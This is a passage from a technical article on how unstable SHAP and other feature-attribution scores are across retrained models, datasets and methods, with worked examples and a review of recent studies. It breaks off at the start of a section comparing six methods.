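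Suppose the target is $x_1 + x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.98. One training run produces the model $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and another produces $0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$. The models' errors are $\pm 0.5(x_1 - x_2)$, so each has a mean squared error of $0.25 \times 2(1 - 0.98) = 0.01$. The target's variance is 3.96, so both models are almost perfect. But $x_1$'s global SHAP score is three times $x_2$'s in the first model, and the ratio is reversed in the second.

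The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001. The Rashomon set contains the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error.

### Why no fixed ranking fits every good model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn the problem into a theorem about rankings of global scores. They consider three properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature $j$ a higher score than feature $k$, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
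- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- Total: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

They call the third property "complete", but they don't mean that the scores add up to the output. They also use "faithful" more narrowly than usual, because they compare the ranking only with the model's scores, which may be wrong.

The theorem states that no ranking can be faithful, stable and total if two good models rank some pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose model $f$ scores $j$ above $k$, and model $f'$ scores $k$ above $j$. A total ranking must place one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it also places $j$ above $k$ for $f'$. But a faithful ranking must place $k$ above $j$ for $f'$, which is a contradiction. If the ranking places $k$ above $j$ instead, the same argument gives a contradiction for $f$.

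Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. The theorem assumes only that the two models conflict. It nearly restates that assumption, as the researchers more or less acknowledge, so the more interesting question is when good models conflict.

If swapping two features would leave the data's distribution unchanged, then swapping them inside a model gives another equally accurate model with their scores exchanged. A training method that favors neither feature will then rank each one higher half the time, so any fixed ranking of the two will be wrong for half the models.

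Correlation alone is not enough, because one feature may simply be more useful. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset that describes cell nuclei by 30 measurements. The flip rate shows how often the order of two features changes between models, and 50% is a coin toss:

| Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
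| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

In data from LendingClub, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed. It is less clear how different two features must be for their order to stay the same. In one simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.9 and true coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Another simulation in the same paper used the same correlation and coefficients and had no flips.

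Caraker and colleagues also prove that conditional SHAP has the same problem when two features are symmetric, provided that some model gives them unequal conditional scores. The proof concerns the order of the scores, and their sizes may barely change. Take the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$, again with a correlation of 0.98, and the input $(1, 1)$. Marginal SHAP gives scores of 1 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1 for the second. Conditional SHAP gives 0.51 and 0.49, then 0.49 and 0.51. The order still flips, but each score changes by only 0.02, which few readers would care about. If the features are exact copies, their conditional scores are equal, so the order doesn't flip. The paper's experiments don't test conditional SHAP, because they use the SHAP package's interventional mode, which computes marginal scores.

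### Boosted trees, the lasso and random forests

Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker and colleagues argue that this gives an advantage to whichever collinear feature the first tree happens to use. If that feature is $x_1$, it absorbs the signal it shares with $x_2$, and only the part of $x_2$ that $x_1$ can't predict is still useful. That part has a variance of $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. They deduce that, over $T$ trees, the model splits on $x_1$ about $T/(2-\rho^2)$ times and on $x_2$ about $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$ times. If scores are proportional to the number of splits, then

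$$\frac{\text{score of } x_1}{\text{score of } x_2} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

At $\rho = 0.9$ the predicted ratio is $1/0.19 = 5.26$. To test this, they trained models of 100 trees on simulated data with two groups of five correlated features, using 30 seeds, and counted the splits:

| | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.7$ | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.95$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted ratio | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
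| Measured, depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Measured, depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Measured, depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The formula predicts far more imbalance than was measured at high correlations, and less than was measured at $\rho = 0.3$. For deeper trees, the measured ratio hardly depends on the correlation.

Part of the explanation is that a single split captures only some of a feature's signal. For a normally distributed feature, the best split captures a share of $2/\pi$, or about 64%. Replacing $\rho^2$ with $0.6\rho^2$ in the formula gives 1.95 at $\rho = 0.9$, close to the measured 1.99 for trees of depth 1. The original argument also assumes that $x_1$ keeps its full signal in every round, but each split on $x_1$ uses some of it up. If the target depends equally on both features, the remaining errors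 then tend to depend more on $x_2$, which helps it catch up.

Estimating SHAP scores from the number of splits is also imprecise. On the breast cancer data, the SHAP score per split varied by about 35% for trees of depth 1 and 66% for trees of depth 6. Caraker and colleagues describe their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions, and the theorem about rankings doesn't depend on them.

They put the ratio for the lasso at infinity for any positive correlation, based on the overly strong claim that the lasso always keeps just one feature from a correlated group. With a target of $x_1 + x_2$, unlimited data and a penalty of $\lambda$ on the absolute coefficients, the lasso gives both features the same coefficient, $1 - \lambda/(1+\rho)$, as long as the penalty is small enough for it to keep either.

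Random forests should divide the credit more evenly because they train their trees independently. If each of 100 splits is equally likely to use either of two features, a typical result is 55 against 45, a ratio of 1.22. With 10,000 splits, a typical result is about 5,050 against 4,950, a ratio of 1.02. The ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows, but which feature ranks first is still random. Caraker and colleagues didn't test the lasso or random forests experimentally.

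### What changes between training runs

Changing the seed often changes several things at once. In the breast cancer experiment, each seed also produced a new train–test split, and 162 of the 435 pairs of features had a flip rate above 10%. When Caraker and colleagues kept the split fixed and varied only the seed, the number fell to 102. The seed has no effect on a boosted model that uses no random sampling of rows or columns, so all 50 such models gave identical rankings. Retraining on new data will still change the results, however. In another test, 67 pairs were unstable when only the seed varied, and 45 were unstable when only the choice of training rows varied.

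Neural networks were less stable on the same data. Across 20 small networks, 380 of the 435 feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%. Some of this instability could have been sampling noise, because the scores came from KernelSHAP. To test this, Caraker and colleagues explained one fixed network 20 times with different background samples. Only 47 pairs were unstable, so most of the variation came from differences between the networks.

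Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared the effects of retraining the model and redrawing the background data on four tabular datasets. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, which had 392 and 988 rows. Redrawing the background data caused more on the two large ones, which had about 45,000 rows each. This makes sense, because more training data leaves less room for the models to differ, while the background sample had 100 rows in every case.

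Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested three sources of randomness in neural network training separately. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in starting weights, only in the order of the training data, or only in dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They compared attributions from gradients, integrated gradients, LRP and a method that hides parts of the input, using only pairs of networks that predicted the same class. On tabular data, different starting weights generally led to the least agreement about the top features. On images, agreement varied less between the three sources.

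They also found that a larger set of near-optimal models didn't necessarily have more varied predictions. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, but their predictions differed more. Counting good models is therefore a poor way to estimate how much their explanations differ.

### A survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets to see how common unstable rankings are. They considered only feature pairs with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value, and called a dataset unstable if the two features in at least one such pair were ranked in their less common order in more than 10% of the models. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

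A single pair of features is enough for a dataset to count toward these figures, even if both features barely affect the output. The 68% is therefore not the share of datasets in which the most important feature changed, although the paper's introduction describes it that way. Datasets with more features have more pairs, which probably explains much of the difference between 35% and 93%.

Caraker and colleagues regard 68% as a conservative lower bound because the survey could easily miss unstable pairs. A pair counts as unstable only if at least 3 of the 20 models disagree with the others. If the true rate of disagreement is 10%, this happens only 32% of the time. (The paper also gives the survey's power as about 60%, which is correct for a true rate of 15%.)

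The survey can also wrongly flag stable pairs. A pair with a true rate of 5%, for example, has a 7.5% chance of being flagged. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they were independent, the chance of flagging at least one would be about 90%. So the true share of unstable datasets could be higher or lower than 68%, but the survey is still good evidence that some reordering among correlated features is normal.

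Local scores can also change. In a simulated lending dataset with five correlated kinds of income, the top-scoring feature for 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models was used.

### Thousands of molecules and few samples

Biologists often use attribution scores to choose which molecules to study next, usually with far more candidates than samples. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable this is, using data from lung cells infected with influenza. Multi-omics data combine measurements of several kinds of molecule, here proteins, lipids and metabolites (the small molecules involved in metabolism). One of the two datasets had 60 samples and 4,896 proteins. The networks processed each kind of molecule separately before combining the results, and the team computed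 the scores with the SHAP package's version of Deep SHAP.

The rankings changed considerably between training runs that differed only in their starting weights and dropout. A molecule near the top in one run could fall below the median in another. Some molecules that ranked low in most runs came near the top in a few, so a researcher who trained the network only once might have picked one of them for follow-up.

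The stability of the rankings also depended on the network's architecture. Claborne and colleagues added as many as 4,000 random noise features to the metabolite data, which gradually disrupted the ranking of the real molecules. In one set of networks, adjusting the layer sizes to match the larger input kept the rankings steadier but made the networks less accurate. In a second set, where the protein part of the network started with larger layers, the same adjustment made the rankings less steady. The ranks they plot for individual molecules come from networks with adjusted layers, so some of the spread may reflect worse models rather than variation among equally good ones.

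Although the rankings changed, a random forest trained on only the top 10% of molecules often still classified infected and uninfected samples perfectly. We would expect this if many different sets of molecules carry the same information, so good predictions from the top-ranked molecules don't show that they matter more than the ones left out. Claborne and colleagues recommend training the model several times and looking at the range of each molecule's ranks.

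Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, turn that range into a score. They had seen the same problem in a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements, where three train–test splits all gave perfect classification but substantially different top genes. Their method draws many random resamples of the data, trains a new model on each, and adds up each feature's absolute SHAP scores over the rows left out of that resample. It then ranks the features by

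$$\text{RoSHAP} = (1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

where $P_0$ is the share of models in which the feature's total is zero, $m$ is the median of the other totals, and $s$ is the standard deviation of all of them. A feature does well if models use it often, give it a large score and give it a similar score each time.

For example, suppose feature A always gets a total of about 10, with a standard deviation of 2. Feature B gets 14 in 60% of the models and zero in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of about 7. Any single model that uses B would rank it above A. RoSHAP gives A a score of $100/2 = 50$ and B a score of $0.6 \times 196/7 \approx 17$.

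Xiang and colleagues tested RoSHAP on simulated data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, ten of which were related to the outcome. With either 10 or 1,000 resamples, RoSHAP ranked eight of the ten among its top 12 features. SHAP scores from a single model ranked five of them in the top 12 and were zero for the feature with the strongest signal. That zero may well have been faithful to the model, which could predict the outcome from the other features.

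The formula can give too much weight to stability. A feature with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01 would get a RoSHAP score of 100, twice that of feature A, though its effect is only a tenth as large. The method also accounts only for randomness from resampling the data, and Xiang and colleagues leave variation from the training process to future work.

### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose a simpler remedy called DASH. The analyst trains about 25 models with different seeds, computes each feature's global SHAP score in every model, and averages the results. If the models are independent, averaging divides the variance of a single model's score by the number of models. DASH reports features as tied when the average can't separate them, so it doesn't rank every pair of features.

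The number of models needed depends on the gap $\Delta$ between two features' true average scores and on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores from one model to the next. To get the order right 95% of the time takes about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. If the gap is half a standard deviation, 11 models are enough. For worst perimeter and worst area in the breast cancer data, it is only about 0.15 standard deviations, which requires about 120 models. With 25 models, this pair still had a flip rate of 29.8%. The paper reports no flips with 50, but it had trained only 50 models in total, so there was only one possible group of that size to average.

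On simulated data, averaging 25 models brought the flip rate below 1% in one experiment. In another, it cut the rate from between 16% and 19% for single models to between 3% and 4%. But if two features are interchangeable, each is equally likely to rank higher, however many models the analyst averages. Averaging shrinks the difference between their scores, but the analyst still has to decide when it is small enough to call a tie. Caraker and colleagues suggest a statistical test for this. With only a few models, though, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the features are equally important.

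A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), reports that a version of DASH with deliberately varied models raised the paper's measure of stability from 0.34 to 0.93 on the breast cancer data. On California house prices, where single models were already stable, the measure rose only from 0.97 to 0.98. One large model with the same total number of trees was the least stable method tested, so the benefit seems to come from averaging independent models rather than from adding trees.

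*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) presents a stricter method than averaging. It keeps only the statements that every good model supports. In one example, the models predicted the price of an expensive house. In every model, the house's top rating for overall quality raised the predicted price most. Three other features, including the size of the garage, also mattered in every model, but their order varied, so the explanation doesn't rank those three against each other. Because a single model can rule out a statement, the remaining statements are more trustworthy, but there may be few of them.

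### What does an average say about the model in use?

Scores averaged over retrained models may not describe any one of those models. Suppose half of the training runs produce $f = x_1$ and the other half produce $f = x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly identical sensor readings. The two features get equal average scores, which correctly shows that training is equally likely to produce a model that uses either sensor. But if the model in use is $f = x_1$, its predictions are ruined when the first sensor breaks and unaffected when the second does. An engineer needs that model's own scores to see this difference.

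Caraker and colleagues make a similar distinction between explaining one model and explaining what a class of models tends to learn. They recommend DASH for the second purpose. For debugging a deployed model, they suggest reporting its own scores alongside the average, with a warning about which rankings are unstable. An average is more useful to a scientist looking for genes to test, who has little reason to care about one training run. When a lender uses a particular model to refuse a loan, that model's scores describe the decision, even if another run would have ranked the reasons differently.

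Vascotto and colleagues average explanations across a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour model, using a different attribution method for each. The average is even harder to interpret, because the three sets of scores measure different things and explain different models.

One way to close the gap is to average the models' predictions as well. Because Shapley values are linear, the SHAP scores of the averaged prediction equal the average of the individual models' scores, as long as the background data are the same. The averaged explanation then describes the system that makes the decision, which in the sensor example relies on both sensors equally. This works for signed local scores, but DASH averages absolute scores, which can make a feature look important even if half the models use it to raise the output and the other half to lower it.

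## Do the scores carry over from one dataset to another?

Whether results carry over from one dataset to another can mean at least three separate questions, and a favorable answer to one is weak evidence about the others. A hospital that adopts a model trained elsewhere may want to know whether the model relies on the same features for its own patients. A biologist who trains a new model on new samples wants to know whether the same genes or bacteria rank highest. Someone choosing between SHAP and DeepLIFT may wonder whether the method that won a public benchmark will also be better on their data.

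### One model, two populations

Marginal SHAP compares a patient with the background data, so the scores can change with the background even if the model and the patient stay the same. In a linear model, a feature's score is $\phi = w(x - \text{mean})$, where the mean is taken over the background data. Suppose blood sugar has a weight of 2 and a patient's value is 10. If the background comes from hospital A, where the average is 8, the score is $2 \times (10 - 8) = +4$. If it comes from hospital B, where the average is 11, the score is $2 \times (10 - 11) = -2$. The patient's prediction is the same in both cases, and one more unit of blood sugar would still raise it by 2. The sign changes only because the patient is above average for hospital A and below average for hospital B.

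Global scores also depend on how much a feature varies. For a normally distributed feature in a linear model, the mean absolute score is about 0.8 times the size of the weight times the standard deviation. Suppose the same model also uses white cell count, with a weight of 3:

| Feature | Weight | Standard deviation, A | Global score, A | Standard deviation, B | Global score, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
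| Blood sugar | 2 | 3 | 4.8 | 1 | 1.6 |
| White cell count | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 2 | 4.8 |

Blood sugar ranks higher at hospital A and white cell count ranks higher at hospital B, although the model hasn't changed.

These figures use each hospital's own patients as background data. If hospital B used hospital A's background instead, a typical patient at B would have a blood sugar score of $2 \times (11 - 8) = +6$, and the global score would be about 6 instead of 1.6. Blood sugar would look important at B even if every patient there had the same value. Either background can be reasonable, but a study comparing two populations has to state which it used.

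Rankings can nevertheless agree well between hospitals. Abraham, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Dense phenotyping from electronic health records enables machine learning-based prediction*, trained boosted trees on the records of 16,857 women at Vanderbilt University's hospitals to predict preterm birth from diagnosis codes recorded before 28 weeks of pregnancy. They then computed SHAP scores for 4,215 other Vanderbilt women and 5,978 women at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The UCSF women were about nine years older on average, and 6% of them gave birth early, compared with 13% at Vanderbilt. Even so, the rank correlation between the two sets of global scores was 0.93, and the two top-15 lists shared ten codes.

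The correlation overstates how well the scores carry over, because it covers every code in the model, including the many that barely matter. A code that the trees never use gets a score of about zero at both hospitals, which counts as agreement. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found the same effect when comparing different models on one dataset. The correlations over all 47 features were between 0.83 and 0.98, largely because most features were unimportant in every model, but the most important features differed substantially between models. For the preterm-birth model, the ten shared codes are therefore more informative than the correlation.

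Abraham and colleagues suggest that the combination of risk factors the model found, and the weights it gave them, generalise across the two groups. The model's performance at UCSF, where its area under the ROC curve was 0.80 compared with 0.72 at Vanderbilt, supports this better than the similar SHAP scores do. Those scores show that one model used its inputs in a similar way for both groups, but a model trained at UCSF might have picked other codes.

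In football data, feature rankings changed from one dataset to another. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) trained random forests and small neural networks on matches from elite leagues, then computed SHAP scores for elite matches and for matches at one university, using elite matches as the background for both. In the neural networks, saves ranked eighth for elite matches and second for university matches. The study concludes that the factors behind performance at elite level don't carry over to university football.

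The experiment can't establish that, because none of the models was trained on university matches. If university goalkeepers make more saves than elite ones, saves will get larger scores against an elite background, just as blood sugar did at hospital B. It would have helped to know how accurately the models predicted university results, but the study left this out by design.

It did retrain each model with five random seeds, which helps to separate noise from a real change in the scores. The average rank correlation between seeds was:

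| Model | Elite matches | University matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Neural network | 0.909 | 0.231 |

The five forests ranked the features differently on university matches than on elite ones, but they all agreed on the university ranking, so training noise can't explain the difference. The five neural networks agreed about elite matches but largely disagreed about university ones. A likely reason is that networks extrapolate in different ways when the inputs are unlike their training data, while a forest's output stops changing beyond the last split. Retraining the models and comparing their scores only on the dataset used for training would have missed this instability.

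The study also compared SHAP with a test that moves one feature at a time to a target one standard deviation better than the elite average, unless the feature is already past it. For the forests, the rank correlation between the two methods fell from 0.93 on elite matches to 0.42 on university matches. The way the two measures are calculated could produce this drop by itself, although *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* treats it as a sign that university football has no stable structure. In a linear model with normally distributed features, both measures are proportional to the weight times the standard deviation on elite data, so they give the same ranking. But if the elite average is 8, the standard deviation is 1 and the weight is 2, a university team with a value of 12 gets a SHAP score of +8 and a score of zero on the other test, because it has already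 passed the target of 9.

### Models trained on separate datasets

Scientists usually care more about whether a separate study would find the same features. *Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer’s disease classifiers* (Chakravarthy, 2026) tested this on four groups of people (cohorts) from earlier studies of gut bacteria, three in China and one in Kazakhstan. For each cohort, Chakravarthy trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using the abundance of 396 genera (groups of related species). Chakravarthy then ranked the genera by mean absolute SHAP score on people left out of the training data.

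The table shows each model's top genus and the logistic regression's area under the ROC curve after training on the same cohort and after training on the other three.

| Cohort | People | Trained on same cohort | Trained on other three | Top genus, logistic regression | Top genus, boosted trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhuang (China) | 86 | 0.665 | 0.506 | *Subdoligranulum* | *Lachnoclostridium* |
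| Ling (China) | 171 | 0.890 | 0.679 | *Akkermansia* | *Akkermansia* |
| Li (China) | 60 | 0.996 | 0.812 | *Akkermansia* | *Bacteroides* |
| Kazakhstan | 84 | 0.737 | 0.609 | *Akkermansia* | *Castellaniella* |

The average Jaccard overlap between two cohorts' top-20 lists was 0.135 for logistic regression and 0.058 for the boosted trees. Two lists typically shared about five of their 20 genera with logistic regression and about two with boosted trees. Both models did better than chance, since two random lists would share about one genus, for an average Jaccard overlap of 0.027. Each genus on the first random list has a 20 in 396 chance of being on the second.

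However, many genera are nearly absent from some cohorts and have little chance of reaching the top 20 there. When Chakravarthy considered only genera found in at least 20% of a cohort's samples, the overlap expected by chance rose to 0.052. The boosted trees' overlap was then 0.063, no longer distinguishable from chance, while the logistic regression's was still clearly higher at 0.135. The difference may arise because this type of logistic regression tends to share weight among correlated genera, whereas boosted trees can concentrate on one of them, as they did with collinear features in repeated training runs.

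Even the stricter comparison treats all the remaining genera as equally likely to rank highly. But global SHAP scores grow with a feature's spread, so a genus whose abundance varies a lot from person to person tends to rank higher in every cohort. Shuffling the diagnoses within each cohort, retraining the models and comparing the new rankings would show how much overlap comes from this alone.

*Akkermansia* is the clearest recurring finding. It ranked first in three of the four logistic regressions, and its coefficient was positive in all four cohorts and all ten training folds. The average signed SHAP score doesn't show this agreement, because it was negative in two cohorts and positive in the other two. As in the GPT-2 experiment, the sign of that average mostly reflects small differences between the explained data and the background, so the coefficient is a better guide to direction.

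Eight other genera, including *Bifidobacterium* and *Lactobacillus*, had a positive coefficient in at least eight of ten folds in one cohort and a negative one in at least eight of ten in another. Any two training sets within a cohort share 89% of their people, so the folds will tend to agree even if the direction is a fluke of that cohort. Their agreement is therefore not strong evidence that the associations reverse, which is why Chakravarthy calls the result descriptive and doesn't test its significance.

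DNA motifs are probably easier to reproduce than rankings of bacteria, because a protein tends to recognise much the same short pattern wherever it binds. But finding a motif again in similar data can be misleading, since the Tn5 enzyme's cutting preferences, for example, could appear as motifs in many datasets made with it. Checking motifs against a different kind of binding experiment, as was done for JASPAR's DeepLIFT motifs, is a more demanding test.

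A recent study of cell lines and time points provides little evidence about whether SHAP rankings carry over, because its models had only two features. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used an RNA molecule's abundance and its abundance rank within the sample to predict how strongly the molecule responds to a gene-silencing tool. They report "high" agreement between SHAP rankings across two cell lines and "moderate" agreement between day 2 and day 7. But two features can only keep their order or swap, so the rank correlation for one comparison is either 1 or −1. The features also carry nearly the same information, so a swap would reveal little about biology. The study's main results on stability come from correlations between the features and the outcome, which don't involve SHAP.

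### What could explain a difference?

Two datasets may give different rankings because the features relate to the outcome differently in each. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics*, Watson (2021) describes a model that classified pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Doctors sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care improved their chances of survival. A model trained on data from a hospital without that policy might well associate asthma with higher risk. Asthma's scores would then have opposite signs in the two models, and both sets of scores could be faithful.

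Even so, the first model's scores would be a poor explanation of what asthma does to someone with pneumonia. If the sign reversed at another hospital, that would suggest hospital policy had created the association, because an effect of the disease itself should change less when the policy changes.

Alternatively, the relationship may be the same in both datasets, but the models may use different features that predict equally well. The rankings may also differ because of noise, which can easily put an unimportant feature in the top 20 when the dataset is small. Watson notes that methods such as SHAP generally don't provide standard errors, which makes it hard to rank biomarkers reliably.

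We can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Keep the same | Change | A large difference suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and background data | The people whose predictions we explain | The populations have different feature values |
| People and background data | The dataset used for training | The two datasets led to different models |
| People, background data and training dataset | The random seed or a resample of the rows | Retraining alone can change the ranking |

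If the two datasets led to different models, the next step is to test each model on the other dataset. If hospital A's model predicts as well at hospital B as B's own model does, B's data provide no evidence that the features relate to the outcome differently there, and the two models are probably alternative ways to use the same information. If A's model does much worse, the hospitals probably differ in that relationship or in how they measure the features.

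Retraining a model on the same dataset shows how much its feature rankings vary from noise alone. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, this gave an average top-five overlap of 0.80 for boosted trees, but only 0.38 for a neural network. An overlap of 0.4 between two datasets would therefore be a large drop for the boosted trees but normal for the network. The training sets being compared should also be the same size, because a ranking from 60 people will be noisier than one from 6,000.

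Knockoffs are another way to control noise, and Watson describes them as an exception to the general lack of error control. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that imitates its correlations with the other features but adds no information about the outcome. The analyst trains a model on both the real features and the copies, and keeps only the features that clearly outperform their copies. This limits the expected share of false discoveries. However, the method requires realistic copies and a new model, so it can't put error bars on the SHAP scores of a model already in use.

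In the Alzheimer's data, the existence of different but equally good models can't fully explain why the rankings differ. Training on the other three cohorts lowered the area under the curve by an average of 0.170 for logistic regression and 0.133 for boosted trees. The area fell in all eight comparisons, although only four of the drops were statistically distinguishable from zero. Noise may still account for much of the difference in rankings, particularly in cohorts where the models barely predicted the disease. Comparing the top-20 lists from two halves of the largest cohort would give a rough idea of how much.

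It's harder to tell whether the remaining difference is biological or technical. Cohort membership accounted for 17.2% of the variation in gut bacteria and diagnosis for 1.4%. Among the three Chinese cohorts, which used the same type of sequencing, the shares were 5.9% and 2.3%. The Kazakh samples were collected in another country and sequenced on another machine, so the data can't show which mattered more. Two standard methods for removing differences between laboratories changed the average area under the curve by at most 0.007. Sequencing some of the same samples in both laboratories would be a more direct test.

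The near-perfect result in the Li cohort shows why a second dataset helps. Chakravarthy repeated the cross-validation with 50 different splits and got almost the same accuracy each time, and none of 1,000 models trained on shuffled diagnoses came close to that accuracy. But models that relied on a technical difference between the patients' samples and the healthy people's would also pass both checks. Models trained on the other cohorts reached 0.812 on the Li cohort, so at least some of the signal was not specific to it.

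### Does the best method stay the best?

Deep SHAP averages DeepLIFT's scores over several references, which takes more computation but has a better theoretical justification. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) tested whether the extra computation improves the results in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. They compared 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most of their measures tested faithfulness, for example by deleting the highest-scoring pixels or checking whether the scores predict the effect of removing random groups of pixels. One measured stability under small changes to the image.

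For Deep SHAP and DeepLIFT, they counted how often each method did better on the same image:

| Dataset | Result |
| --- | --- |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | Deep SHAP did better on 60–80% of images for most measures |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | The difference was much smaller |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | DeepLIFT did better on most images for almost all measures |

The ImageNet result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, the share of the 256 images on which one scored better would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so even 60% is more than three standard errors from an even split. But a method can score better on most images by only a small margin, and the two methods' scores on these measures were very similar.

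The reversal on MNIST may have to do with the black background. Deep SHAP can compare an image with other digits, and it then credits black pixels where those digits have a white stroke. The absence of a stroke may help the network to recognise the digit. However, the main deletion test replaces pixels with the dataset's average value, which is close to black on MNIST, so deleting a black pixel changes little. Deep SHAP would then lose points for crediting black pixels, even if their blackness helps the network.

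The networks also differed between these three datasets, so the data may not be the only cause. CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, allow a cleaner comparison because their images are the same size and Gevaert and colleagues used the same network design for both. On SVHN, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP beat random scores on every measure. On CIFAR-10, they did well on some measures, while Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did better on others. The methods may have different strengths because Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP score whole regions of an image, while DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP score individual pixels.

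Simulated data can also show what makes a method look good or bad. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) generated 24 datasets with two features, varying the correlation between the features and the share of labels flipped at random. In half of the datasets the label depended on both features through XOR, and in the other half on only one. They trained decision trees and random forests, then compared the scores from six explanation methods with the scores they considered correct. The results depended on the data. For example, the path-based method for trees was sensitive to noise, and the SHAP methods always favoured one feature over the other.

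Some of these apparent errors may accurately describe the trained models. The two features have equal roles in XOR, so Ayad and colleagues expected equal scores. But on the XOR data with uncorrelated features and no flipped labels, the random forest was only 85% accurate, and its built-in importance measure gave the features 0.69 and 0.31. A faithful explanation of that forest could well give unequal scores too. In one of the datasets with half the labels flipped, the decision tree used only the irrelevant feature, so a method that correctly reported this would have done badly.

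The choice of correct scores also favours some methods. When the label depends on only one feature, Ayad and colleagues set the correct importance of the other feature equal to its correlation with the first. Marginal SHAP gives an unused feature a score of zero, so it would appear less accurate as the correlation rises, even if it described the model perfectly. Conditional SHAP would have an advantage on the same data.

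Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend running a small benchmark on one's own data and model instead of relying on published rankings. In their example, they tried all the measures on 64 ImageNet images, then discarded those that ranked the methods inconsistently from one image to the next and those that largely duplicated one another. Grad-CAM beat Deep SHAP on most of the remaining measures and required much less computation. But Deep SHAP was far better on two of them, including the number of pixels that had to be deleted to change the prediction, so a developer who mainly cares about that number would still have good reason to use it.

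## Why do methods disagree, and how do people use the scores?

People who run several attribution methods on the same prediction often get conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

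Nearly all of them thought that the sizes of scores from different methods weren't comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision, and we compare their top four features:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Income (+) | Income (−) |
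| 2 | Debt (−) | Debt (−) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Years in job (+) |
| 4 | Years in job (+) | Region (+) |

Feature agreement is the share of the top features that appear in both lists, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Rank agreement also requires the same position, and only income and debt qualify (0.5). Sign agreement requires the same sign, whatever the position, and only debt and years in job qualify (0.5). Signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign, and only debt qualifies (0.25). Two further measures, rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods rank in the same order, apply to any set of features the user chooses.

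### Six methods on four datasets

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used data on criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset, with seven features), German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For methods that rely on sampling, they used either enough samples to get stable scores or far more than earlier work recommended, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

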